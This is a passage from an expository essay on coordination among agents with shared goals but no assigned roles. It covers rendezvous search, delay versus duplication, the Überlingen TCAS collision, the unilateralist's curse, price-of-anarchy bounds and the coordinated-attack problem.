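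Players can start with probabilities for each other's strategies and update them as they play, but this does not guarantee that they will coordinate. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that such players eventually predict each other correctly, provided that their starting beliefs do not rule out what actually happens. Goyal and Janssen argue that this condition is very demanding. In their example, player 2 always plays right, but player 1 believes that player 2 will play right for some number of rounds and then left for ever, with probability 2/3 for no rounds of right, 2/9 for one, 2/27 for two and so on. However often player 2 plays right, player 1 still expects left next time with probability 2/3, so keeps playing left and never matches. If player 1 had given "always right" a probability of just 1 per cent, right would have become the better bet after four rounds. But there are far more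 possible strategies than anyone can give a positive probability to, so players need some shared sense of which strategies are normal. Goyal and Janssen regard this shared sense as itself a convention.

Some games have only one optimal rule. For example, when players have three options and no shared names for them, players who have matched should repeat that choice, because they have no shared way to tell the other two options apart and so cannot be sure of switching to the same one.

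Kuusisto and Rönnholm reply that this is the normal case in their setting, where the game ends at the first match. They prove that the rule with the shortest expected time is unique for every number of options except four, and conclude that rational players should arguably adopt it. With four options, after a first mismatch, the expected time is the same whether players return to the two options they have tried or pick a new one. If one player returns and the other picks a new option, all four options have different histories, so the players could match immediately on any of them, but only if they share a rule for choosing it.

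The reply works for the games that Kuusisto and Rönnholm study, as long as the players also agree on whether to minimise the expected time or the guaranteed time. It does not help players who have to keep coordinating after their first success. The fact that only one rule is optimal also does not by itself give a player a reason to expect the other to follow it, just as the higher payoff in room A does not give one neighbour a reason to expect the other there.

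### Searching for each other

Wait-or-move is fast because each player sees what the other chose. Two friends who have lost each other in a large building do not have this information, so their search takes much longer. Steve Alpern introduced this problem in 1976. *Codes, Lower Bounds, and Phase Transitions in the Symmetric Rendezvous Problem* (Dani, Hayes and colleagues, 2016) quotes a version in which two friends have agreed to meet at the Mozart Café in Vienna and learn on arrival that the city has *n* cafés of that name. Each can visit one café a day, and they have no common list. Two devices looking for a shared radio frequency can face the same difficulty.

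If the friends had agreed on roles beforehand, one could stay put while the other visited every café, one per day. They would meet within *n* days, and after (*n* + 1)/2 days on average. No plan can do better without a common list. Whatever the friends do without one, their chance of being in the same place on any day is 1/*n*, so the chance that they have met by day *t* is at most *t*/*n*. The plan with agreed roles reaches this limit every day because the searcher never visits the same café twice.

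Without roles, both friends have to follow the same strategy. If both stay put, they never meet. If both follow a fixed sequence of visits, they may chase each other forever, so the expected time is infinite, as *Faster Symmetric Rendezvous on Four or More Locations* (2026) notes. If both choose a location at random each day, they need *n* days on average.

Anderson and Weber (1990), in *The rendezvous problem on discrete locations*, found a better strategy. The friends divide time into blocks long enough for a complete tour. At the start of each block, each friend decides at random either to stay put or to tour all the locations in random order. When *n* is large, they should stay with probability of about one quarter. The possibilities for a single block are then roughly these:

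| What the friends do | Probability | Chance of meeting in the block | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stays, the other tours | 0.37 | 1 | 0.50*n* |
| Both tour | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.63*n* |
| Both stay | 0.06 | close to 0 | *n* |

A block takes about 0.605*n* steps on average, counting only the time until the friends meet, and succeeds with probability about 0.73. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an expected time of about 0.829*n*. The friends should tour more often than they stay because they have a good chance of meeting if both tour but waste the whole block if both stay. If they tossed a fair coin instead, the expected time would rise to about *n*, no better than wandering at random.

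With a hundred locations, the friends need about 50 steps if they have agreed on roles, about 83 with the Anderson-Weber strategy and 100 if they wander at random. If they had a common list, they could both go to its first location and meet in one step. Most of the delay therefore comes from the lack of shared names for the locations, and the lack of agreed roles adds about 33 steps.

Mathematicians still don't know whether the friends could do better without roles. For two locations, the Anderson-Weber strategy is the same as tossing coins in the corridor, and it is optimal. Anderson and Weber also claimed to have proved that it was optimal for three, but the proof contained an error, and a correct one took another fifteen years. Weber, in *The Rendezvous Problem*, dates it to 2006. With three locations, friends who start apart should stay with probability one third and tour the other two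 locations with probability two thirds. They meet in two thirds of the blocks and spend an average of 5/3 steps on each, so the expected time is 5/2 steps. (The 1990 paper gave 8/3 because it counted a random first choice of location as a step.)

At four locations the strategy is no longer optimal. Weber found one that is better, but only by a tiny fraction of one per cent. *On the effect of symmetry requirement for rendezvous on the complete graph* (2020) records the conjecture that no strategy improves on 0.829*n* when the number of locations is very large. As of April 2026, the best strategies for four or more locations were still unknown, and according to *Faster Symmetric Rendezvous on Four or More Locations* a proof of the conjecture for large numbers seemed out of reach. Nobody had even proved that meeting takes longer when there are more locations. This needs proof because extra options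 can make coordination faster, as a third option does in the repeated matching games.

Dani and colleagues proved that any symmetric strategy needs at least 0.638*n* steps on average when *n* is large. The lack of roles therefore adds between 0.14*n* and 0.33*n* steps. They also studied how long the friends need to be almost certain of meeting. Under the Anderson-Weber strategy, about one pair in 190 is still apart after four blocks, and this share does not shrink as the number of locations grows. Dani and colleagues found a symmetric strategy whose chance of failure within 4*n* steps does shrink towards zero, and proved that this cannot be achieved in less time.

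To be certain of meeting, the friends need about *n* steps in which the same friend waits while the other searches. If each independently waits half the time, friend 1 waits while friend 2 searches in only a quarter of all steps, so they need about 4*n* steps in total. Dani and colleagues designed a set of patterns that provides enough of these steps. But their proven bound on the chance of failure falls only in proportion to 1/log *n*, so the advantage over Anderson and Weber's strategy may appear only when *n* is enormous.

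If the friends could leave notes in the rooms, the expected time could fall to a multiple of the square root of *n*. Anderson and Weber report that the words "I was here" would be enough.

### Waiting as a signal

A friend who waits helps only if the other is searching. In the corridor, a person who stands still gives the other no clue about which side to take. But in some games, a player who waits reveals what they intend to do next.

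In *Coordination via delay*, Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger (2023) study players who can choose a safe action or a risky one that gives a higher payoff if everybody chooses it. In a two-player version, the safe action always gives a payoff of 3. The risky action gives each player 4 if both choose it and gives 0 to a player who chooses it alone. If they must choose at the same time, a player who cares only about their own payoff should choose the risky action only when the other does so with probability above three quarters.

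Jin and colleagues then add an earlier period, in which each player can either take the safe action irrevocably or wait at no cost. Players who wait learn whether anyone has taken the safe action, and then make their choice. The argument that both will end up choosing the risky action has three steps:

1. A player who waits and learns that the other has taken the safe action should take it too, since the risky action would now pay nothing.
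2. A player who means to take the safe action whatever happens gets 3 now or 3 later. Waiting might mislead the other player into taking the risky action and getting 0. If the first player cares even slightly about the other's payoff, they should take the safe action at once.
3. A player who has waited is therefore not planning to take the safe action regardless. So it is best to wait, and then to take the risky action if the other player has also waited. This pays 4 if the other player reasons in the same way, and 3 if the other takes the safe action immediately.

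At each step, the players rule out a strategy that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. The usual test for an equilibrium does not lead to the same conclusion, because "both wait, then both take the safe action" is an equilibrium even with the extra period. Neither player would gain by taking the risky action alone. Still, in the experiments of Jin and colleagues, groups of four reached the best outcome significantly more often when they could wait.

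Waiting works as a signal only if the safe action is the only one that players cannot take back. If they can reverse both actions, their early choices do not commit them to anything, and the argument no longer singles out one outcome. If only the risky action is irreversible, either of two players can take it first and rely on the other to follow. This does not work reliably with three or more players, because the first to act cannot be sure that all the others will follow. If players lose something by waiting, waiting can still work as a signal, but it no longer guarantees the best outcome.

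Each player in this model cares about their own payoff and gives the other's only an infinitesimal weight, which matters in step 2, where the player's own payoff is the same either way. If both players wanted to maximise the sum of the two payoffs, step 2 would follow from their shared objective. They would also need less confidence to take the risk without the extra period. The possible totals would be 8, 6 and 3, so the risky action would be better whenever the other player's probability of taking it exceeded three eighths.

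### Delay or duplication

In the corridor, a failed attempt wastes a few seconds. When the task takes a lot of effort, the agents may waste all of one agent's work if both act, and they lose time if both hold back. Bolton and Farrell (1990), in *Decentralization, Duplication, and Delay*, study this problem with firms that can enter a market with room for only one. Each firm knows its own cost of entering but not its rival's.

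Suppose that serving a market is worth 1 to society, and that each of two firms has a cost of 0.2 with probability 0.3 and a cost of 0.6 otherwise. A firm that enters alone collects 0.7, and if both enter, each collects 0.1. A low-cost firm should enter at once, since it expects a profit of 0.32 even with the risk that its rival also enters. A high-cost firm would expect a loss of 0.08, so it waits. If neither enters in the first period, each knows that the other also has a high cost, and each then enters with probability one sixth in every period until at least one does. At that probability, the expected profit from entering is zero, so each firm is indifferent between entering and waiting.

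Waiting is useful here because it lets a cheaper firm go first. A central planner who knew neither firm's cost could pick one at random, which would avoid both delay and duplication but would often select the more expensive firm. On average, the value to society, after subtracting the costs of entry, would be:

| Who decides | Net value |
|---|---|
| A planner who knows both costs | 0.604 |
| A planner who knows neither cost and picks at random | 0.520 |
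| The firms, if delay costs nothing | 0.559 |
| The firms, if the opportunity lasts for only one period | 0.390 |

This agrees with Bolton and Farrell's general conclusion that leaving the decision to the firms is a good idea when the problem is not urgent or when the firms have a great deal of private information. When the problem is urgent and private information matters less, even an ignorant planner does better. Bolton and Farrell also find that the coordination problem disappears as the number of firms becomes very large, if everyone knows how costs are distributed. Each firm can then predict quite accurately how many others have lower costs, and can decide at once whether to enter.

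Each firm wants the profit for itself, so the firms are not a team, and this affects how long they wait. If a lone entrant collected 0.8 instead of 0.7, the market would be worth the same to society, but two high-cost firms would each enter with probability 2/7 per period instead of 1/6. The chance that they eventually entered together would rise from 1/11 to 1/6.

A team would not care how its members divided the proceeds, but two indistinguishable members would still have to trade delay against duplication. If each enters with probability *p* per period, they duplicate the work with probability *p*/(2 − *p*), and the average delay is 1/(*p*(2 − *p*)) − 1 periods. Raising *p* shortens the delay but makes duplication more likely. If each period of delay reduced the remaining value by a tenth, two high-cost members would do best with a *p* of about one fifth.

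Private interests can also make agents hold out on purpose. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, by Farrell and Simcoe, examines committees whose members must agree on a technical standard but favour different proposals. Each side waits for the other to give way. This tends to select better proposals but takes time, so an immediate random choice can sometimes do better. A neutral participant who breaks deadlocks can improve on both methods, even without knowing which proposal is better.

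## How much worse can the outcome be?

Agents who can try again after a failure usually lose only time, but agents with a single attempt can lose everything they stood to gain, and sometimes far more.

### When a clash does damage

A roofer who cannot see whether the helper is holding the ladder has to weigh a modest gain against the risk of a fall. In Lewis's payoffs, the pair get 3 for a safe descent, 1 if the roofer stays put while the helper does another job, 0 if the roofer stays put while the helper holds the ladder, and −26 for a fall. If the payoff for a fall is −*k* instead of −26, the roofer should step down only when the helper's chance of holding the ladder is above (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 4). The helper should hold the ladder when the roofer's chance of stepping down is above 1/(*k* + 4).

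| Harm from a fall (*k*) | Confidence the roofer needs | Confidence the helper needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 26 | 0.90 | 0.033 |
| 296 | 0.99 | 0.003 |

Unless the roofer is certain, a large enough penalty makes staying on the roof the best reply, even though staying can bring the pair at most 1 when they could have had 3. The helper's threshold moves the other way as the penalty grows, because the helper's dangerous choice is to walk off.

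A penalty that falls equally on every mismatch has a much smaller effect. Suppose that in the burning building both rescuers die if they go to different rooms, so that a mismatch is worth −2 instead of 0. Each should then go to room A if the other goes there with probability above 3/7, up from 1/3. Even an enormous penalty would only push this threshold towards one half, because going to room B risks the same penalty.

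The penalty matters much more when the neighbours can avoid the risk altogether. Suppose either neighbour can call off the rescue and leave it to a fire crew that is certain to save one child. With the same penalty of 2, going to A is better than calling it off only when *p* is above three quarters, and this threshold approaches 1 as the penalty grows. Going to B is never better than calling it off.

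### Two aircraft that both descended

Two aircraft on a collision course at the same height have an anti-coordination problem. Both crews want only to avoid a collision, and they are safe if one climbs and the other descends. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 passenger aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany because both descended, killing all 71 people on board.

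Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from the recorders. According to their *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet on courses that crossed at right angles. Both carried working TCAS, collision-avoidance equipment that tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. At that height, TCAS warns the crew about 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach and issues an instruction to climb or descend at about 35 seconds.

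| Seconds before the collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | | Controller begins telling the crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS: descend. The captain complies | TCAS: climb. The crew has just begun to descend |
| 29 | | Controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS: descend faster | |
| 13 | Crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear | |
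| 8 | | TCAS: climb faster. The crew keeps descending |

The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and a telephone fault had distracted him. He gave the instruction a minute too late to keep the aircraft properly separated, and he did not know what TCAS instructions either crew had received. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out twice that the TCAS command was to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down.

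There were two workable plans. Under the controller's plan, the Tupolev would descend and the Boeing would stay level. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, so if the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. Under the TCAS plan, the Tupolev would climb and the Boeing would descend. The Tupolev crew followed the controller's plan and the Boeing crew followed the TCAS plan, so both aircraft descended.

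The BFU blamed the late instruction, the Tupolev's manoeuvre against the TCAS advice, and the rules. The Tupolev's operations manual ranked air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions and described TCAS as an additional aid, although another passage prohibited manoeuvres against its advice. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control. International rules let pilots use their own judgement. The Boeing operator's manual, by contrast, required crews to act on the advice immediately. The investigators concluded that the Tupolev crew had not considered that the other aircraft was very likely receiving the opposite advice.

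TCAS itself solves the anti-coordination problem well. Each unit works out whether climbing or descending would leave more vertical distance at the closest point, and it avoids making the aircraft cross each other's height if it can. The first unit to choose transmits its choice, and the other takes the opposite direction. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit whose transponder has the higher identification number reverses. The numbers are arbitrary, but no two aircraft share one, so they can settle which unit reverses, just as who called first can settle who calls back after a dropped call. At Überlingen the units did not need the numbers, because the Boeing was about 50 feet lower and so got the advice to descend.

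The equipment could also reverse its advice, but only if the aircraft had already moved more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Boeing and the Tupolev descended at nearly the same rate and were still less than 100 feet apart eight seconds before the collision, so the advice never changed. Version 7.1 of TCAS, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) evaluated, corrects two potential safety problems in earlier versions. One was in this reversal logic, which can now detect when two aircraft are both climbing or both descending because one crew is not following its advice.

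Even with better logic, crews need to know whom to obey when TCAS and a controller disagree. In October 2002, BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller gives a contrary instruction before, during or after the advice. The investigators reasoned that the system makes sense only if crews worldwide rely on it. They later recommended that the equipment also transmit its advice to controllers automatically. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo* has since added provisions, applicable from 3 November 2022, for a successor system for large commercial aircraft.

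### Nobody acts, or several do

The two TCAS units always have something to tell them apart. Suppose instead that ten identical radio stations have the same urgent message to send on one shared channel. The message gets through only if exactly one station transmits, because nobody hears it if none does, and the signals garble one another if several do. If one station were chosen in advance, the message would always get through. Otherwise, all ten have to follow the same rule, and unless that rule involves chance, either all of them transmit or none does, so the message fails.

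Let each of *n* stations transmit with probability *p*, independently of the rest. A particular station is the only one to transmit with probability *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Any of the *n* stations could be that one, so the chance that exactly one transmits is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Its derivative with respect to *p* is *n*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻²(1 − *np*), which is positive when *p* is below 1/*n* and negative when it is above. The best probability is therefore 1/*n*, which gives one transmission on average and a success chance of (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹.

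| Agents | Exactly one acts | Nobody acts | Two or more act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| 5 | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| 10 | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% | 26% |

The chance of success, (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹, keeps falling as *n* grows because its reciprocal, (1 + 1/(*n* − 1))ⁿ⁻¹, rises towards *e*, about 2.718. The chance therefore falls towards 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent. A large group with no way to assign the job loses nearly two thirds of what a group with an appointed agent would get. If the stations can detect a failure and try again, they lose time instead, and a large group needs about 2.7 rounds on average.

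When every station transmits with probability 1/*n*, no station can improve the outcome alone, because the chance of success is the same whether it transmits or stays silent. This is an equilibrium, and the best one available to the stations unless they find some way to tell themselves apart.

Omission and duplication are rarely equally harmful. Suppose the power fails in a building with ten flats and somebody has to phone the electricity company. A report is worth 1 to the residents as a group, and each call reduces that value by *c*, whether or not someone else has already called. If each of the *n* residents calls with probability *p*, the expected value is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *ncp*, which is highest when (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ equals *c*. If *c* is 0.1, each of the ten should call with probability 0.23. They then make 2.3 calls on average, and nobody calls in about 8 per cent of power cuts. The expected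 value is then 0.70, compared with 0.90 if they had chosen a caller beforehand.

If each call subtracts only 0.01 from the net value, each agent should call with probability 0.40. They make four calls on average, and the chance that nobody calls falls to 0.6 per cent. The net value is 0.95, compared with 0.99 with a chosen caller. When acting takes little effort and the task is important, a team without roles should accept a lot of duplication, and it then loses little. Experiments can test whether people in a crowd behave anything like this.

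### One agent's mistaken judgement

Agents with the same aim can disagree about whether anyone should act, because each has seen different evidence. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) describe twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the harm would outweigh the benefit. The twentieth makes a more favourable estimate and releases the particles, changing the climate for everyone.

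Suppose that the project would do harm, and that each of *n* agents has an independent probability *q* of mistakenly judging it beneficial. All of them get it right with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so at least one goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With twenty countries and a 5 per cent chance of error each, this is 64 per cent, even if no country is selfish or biased. The most optimistic agent determines whether the project goes ahead, and the more agents there are, the further the highest estimate is likely to lie above the truth. Bidders at an auction have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, when the person who most overestimates an item's value ends up buying it.

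The formula assumes that the governments' errors are independent. If all twenty governments relied on the same misleading study, they would be wrong together, and the risk would stay close to 5 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues also model each agent's estimate as the true value plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single agent mistakes it for a positive value 16 per cent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 per cent, and with five it is 58 per cent.

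The curse also lowers the average outcome in this model. Suppose the true values of possible projects are normally distributed too, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone who always knew the true value would gain an average of 0.40 per project, counting a project not undertaken as 0. One agent acting on a single estimate gains 0.28. Five agents who each act on their own estimates gain 0.21 as a group, and twenty gain only 0.09, so either group would do better if it left the decision to any one of its members.

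### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents who want the common good should become less willing to act alone, or to block others alone, by just enough to remove the bias. They suggest three ways to do this.

The agents can share their evidence and reasoning. In the five-agent model, a group that pooled all its estimates would gain 0.36 per project, close to the maximum of 0.40. But talking takes time, the agents may not know of one another, and sometimes disclosure is itself the risky act. In one of the paper's examples, a group of scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV must decide whether to publish.

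Agents who can't communicate can still correct for the curse individually. An agent's decision to act makes a difference only if everybody else has decided against acting, so the agent should estimate the project's value on the assumption that all the others judged it unfavourably. In the model, two agents should each act only if their own estimate is above 0.54, and four only if it is above about 1. An agent who acts on any positive estimate is not making a best reply to others who do the same. But to find the right threshold, agents have to know how many others there are, how reliable the estimates are and what rule the others follow. According to the paper, it is doubtful that people can usually do this.

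The agents can also keep their own opinions and defer to the group in what they do. They might follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or act only if they believe that a majority would approve. Even an arbitrary rule such as "the tallest person decides" removes the bias towards action, although it leaves the group exposed to that one person's errors. In the five-agent model, the rules compare as follows:

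| Rule | A harmful project (value −1) goes ahead | A beneficial project (value +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can start it | 58% | over 99.9% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| Anyone can block it | under 0.1% | 42% |

The last row supports an important objection to caution. If a project needs everyone's consent, the member with the most pessimistic estimate decides, and the group rejects most beneficial projects of this kind. A team that responds to the curse by giving each member a veto will therefore act too rarely instead of too often. Bostrom and colleagues accept this and count it as a form of the same curse. Their example is the Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agreed to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, and he had to stay.

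Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, concludes that people who could each block a project should raise their estimates of its benefits, just as people who could each start one should lower theirs. He agrees with the theory but thinks that institutions already control the curse in many fields. A researcher who finds a promising molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because drug development has many later stages for detecting dangers. Markets are meant to encourage entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people think worthless. In these cases, later tests or customers can still stop the project after the first person acts.

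Armstrong argues that the curse matters most where no such protection exists, and he names small risks of extreme disaster, areas with weak regulation, and new technologies. He places laboratory work that makes flu viruses more dangerous in the first group, because scientific review developed to handle ordinary research. He also cites leaded petrol, which spread in the 1920s, when governments had little ability to catch pollution. His examples make the claim plausible, but they do not measure how well institutions control the curse.

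Other critics think the principle of conformity would do harm. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that people who defied the majority, such as Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, have often done great good. Fear of punishment, loyalty and the habit of conforming already discourage independent action, so another reason to conform would mainly slow progress.

Bostrom and colleagues had raised much of this themselves. They call it embarrassing that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. One reply they give is that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. They cite Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859, when many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. Another reply is that the curse may have usefully offset too much deference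 to authority. But they concede that if that deference persists, removing the curse alone could make matters worse.

The historical cases are also weaker evidence about teams than they seem. A reader commenting on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Galileo and the Church did not share values, and the same is true of Schindler and the government he defied. The model concerns agents who disagree only about the facts. When agents disagree about what is good, a majority's opposition to an act is much weaker evidence that the act would be a mistake.

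### How bad can an equilibrium be?

Computer scientists have looked for guarantees that cover whole classes of games. They compare the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome and call the ratio the price of anarchy. Some write it as a number above 1 and others as the fraction of the optimum that the agents reach.

In the best-known guarantee, Adrian Vetta proved in 2002 that every equilibrium in one large class of games achieves at least half of the best possible total value. The total value in these games must have diminishing returns, or "submodularity", meaning that an addition is worth no more when the group already has more. *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups* (2016) lists the other conditions. An addition must never lower the total value, each agent must receive at least as much as the group would lose if that agent dropped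 out, and the agents' payoffs must not add up to more than the total value.

Agents with a shared objective break the last condition, since each of them counts the entire total as its own payoff. But Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, prove that the guarantee of one half still holds however much weight each agent gives to the total, including when agents care about nothing else. For such agents, the proof has four steps:

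1. At an equilibrium, no agent can raise the total by switching alone to its part in the optimal plan. So what each agent now contributes is at least what its optimal part would add to the others' current choices.
2. Because returns diminish, the agents' current contributions add up to no more than the current total.
3. Suppose the agents could add all their optimal parts to what they are already doing. The result would be worth at least the optimum, since additions do no harm. Because returns diminish, the optimal parts taken one at a time would add at least as much in all. Their separate gains therefore come to at least the optimum minus the current total.
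4. The current total is thus at least the optimum minus the current total, which makes it at least half the optimum.

A search party can end up covering only half as many valleys as it could. Suppose searcher 1 can cover the north valley or the south valley, while searcher 2 can cover the north valley or stay at the base. If searcher 1 is in the north and searcher 2 is at the base, they cover one valley. They would still cover only one if searcher 1 alone moved south or searcher 2 alone went north. To cover both valleys, both searchers must change. This example is adapted from one that Chen and colleagues use to show that the guarantee cannot be higher than one half.

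A designer can sometimes do better by giving each agent a goal that differs from the group's. In covering games, where agents choose what to cover and the team counts each thing once, Martin Gairing found individual goals that raise the guarantee to 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent. *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (2021) extends this result to a wider class of resource problems, where the guarantee approaches 100 per cent as returns diminish less steeply. These guarantees depend on what the agents know about one another. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (2026) finds that, in covering games, a single communication failure lowers even the best design's guarantee to below 50 per cent. When returns diminish slowly enough, the guarantee stays above 50 per cent even if no agent can see what the others are doing.

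When Vetta's conditions do not hold, equilibria can be much worse. The radio stations reach only 37 per cent of the optimum when there are many, because a second transmission makes the first worthless.

In some games, a shared objective makes the worst equilibrium worse. Suppose ten households use a water pipeline with a total cost of *K*, which they split equally, and they could all use another pipeline that costs 1. A household that cares only about its own bill will switch as soon as *K* is above 10, because its share is then more than 1. A household that wants to reduce the group's total cost will not switch alone, however large *K* is, because the other nine would still need the old pipeline and the total would rise from *K* to *K* + 1. Chen and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that the price of anarchy in such games has no upper limit when everyone is fully altruistic,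 but is at most the number of players when everyone is selfish. The best equilibrium does improve with altruism, because the optimum is an equilibrium when the players share an objective.

The Hi-Lo game also breaks the condition of diminishing returns, since one rescuer alone in room A achieves nothing and a second makes the rescue possible. In the original fire, both going to B saves one child instead of two, half the optimum. Putting more people in room A increases the loss without limit, and both going to B remains an equilibrium. With 200 people in room A, that equilibrium would achieve half of one per cent of the optimum.

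However, an equilibrium that bad is easy to leave. With 200 people in room A, a neighbour should go there as soon as the chance of meeting the other exceeds 1 in 201. A penalty for clashing can make even a very bad equilibrium hard to leave. If the roofer and helper stood to gain 300 instead of 3, and a fall had a payoff of −2,699, the roofer would still need to be 90 per cent sure of the helper. A roofer who was only 80 per cent sure would be right to stay on the roof, even though the pair can get at most 1 there.

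## How much communication does a team need?

The helper on the ground can settle the roofer's doubts about the ladder by calling "I've got it", because neither of them would gain from a lie.

In a matching game, one announcement by one agent is enough if it is certain to arrive. The speaker names an option. The listener expects the speaker to pick it, so the listener does best to pick it too. The speaker can predict this and therefore does best to keep to the named option. With a hundred equally good options, the announcement raises the chance of a match from 1 per cent to 100 per cent. In a Hi-Lo game, the speaker also does best to name High.

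This assumes that the listener takes the words at their usual meaning. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (Heller and Kuzmics, 2021) points out that the chance to talk adds equilibria to a game and removes none. If the listener ignores every message, the speaker may as well talk at random, and the listener is then right to ignore the messages. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. People with a common language and a common aim have little reason to end up in one, but the payoff table alone does not rule it out.

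Announcements can also fail when both agents make them at once. Suppose the two people on a dropped call text each other "I'll call you" at the same moment. They still don't know who should call. If each chooses at random between "I'll call you" and "you call me", the texts are compatible half the time, which is no better than ringing or waiting at random. Messages that carry more information would help. If each texts a random number from 1 to 100 and the person with the higher number calls, they fail only when the numbers are equal, one time in a hundred. But both must already know this rule.

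Heller and Kuzmics show that players need little communication once such a rule exists. Their players choose between left and right, and each privately prefers one side, so they do not have a shared objective. Before choosing, both say "left" or "right" at the same time. If they name the same side, they both take it, and if they differ, they can both take a fixed side, such as left, so they never miscoordinate.

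### Leaders, roles and shared signals

A team can avoid conflicting announcements by agreeing beforehand on a leader whose announcements everyone will follow. It can also do without announcements by assigning roles in advance, such as having the original caller always ring back when a call is cut off. However, a leader can use information that arrives after the team has made its agreement.

A random signal that everyone sees can replace a leader. Suppose ten radio stations share a channel and are numbered 0 to 9. If they all see the same random digit, the station with that number can transmit while the rest stay silent. For a team, this is no better than always letting station 4 transmit, because the average value of several joint plans can't exceed the value of the best one. The signal can still help the team choose among equally good plans or share out the work.

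*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two ways a group can acquire common knowledge, both taken from psychologists Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall. People can belong to a community that has learned the same thing, as licensed drivers have learned what a red light means, or they can be present together when something happens. Hearing the same news separately does not give them common knowledge.

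Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about muddy children. In its two-child version, Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know, and then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The first time, both say no. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way about himself, and the second time, both say yes. If the father had told each child privately instead, neither could ever have worked it out, because Alice's reasoning depends on knowing that Bob heard the announcement.

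### When a message may not arrive

The sender of an unreliable message is in an even worse position, not knowing whether even the intended listener heard it. The computer scientist Jim Gray described this difficulty in 1978 as the coordinated-attack problem. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Their generals have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or captured. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. On this night, the messenger happens to get through every time. How long will it take them to coordinate an attack?

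They can never do it. General A sends "attack at dawn", but will not attack without knowing that the message arrived, so general B sends a confirmation. B will not attack without knowing that the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm that, and so on. Halpern and Moses turn this into a proof that no plan can work:

1. Suppose some plan does guarantee that the generals attack together or not at all, and that it sometimes leads to an attack. Take the attack that follows the smallest number of delivered messages.
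2. That number cannot be zero, because B would then be attacking without having heard of any attack.
3. Now suppose that the last of those messages had gone astray. Its sender would not have noticed any difference, so would still have attacked.
4. Under the plan nobody ever attacks alone, so the other general would have attacked as well, without that message. The generals would then have attacked after fewer deliveries than the smallest number, which is a contradiction.

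Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge. After the first, B knows of the plan; after the second, A knows that B knows; and after the third, B knows that A knows that B knows. Halpern and Moses prove that to guarantee a joint attack, the generals need infinitely many levels, called common knowledge of the attack, and that the generals cannot create common knowledge over a channel that might fail.

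Despite the proof, the generals can agree, while they are still together, to attack on Tuesday whatever happens. But they cannot guarantee a joint response to something that only one of them learns later.

### A guarantee and a good bet

The generals in the puzzle refuse to accept any risk at all. A team that wants the highest expected payoff would not be so strict. Suppose that a joint attack is worth 10 to the generals, a lone attack by either costs them 100, and each messenger has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting lost. Suppose also that only A can see whether the enemy is vulnerable, which happens on one night in ten. On a night without a message, B can then be almost certain that there is no opportunity, and should stay in camp. When there is an opportunity, some possible plans compare as follows:

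| Plan | Both attack | One attacks alone | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever attacks | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| A sends one messenger and attacks; B attacks on hearing | 99% | 1% | 8.9 |
| The same, but A attacks only after a confirmation | 98.01% | 0.99% | 8.81 |
| A sends two messengers and attacks; B attacks on hearing | 99.99% | 0.01% | 9.99 |

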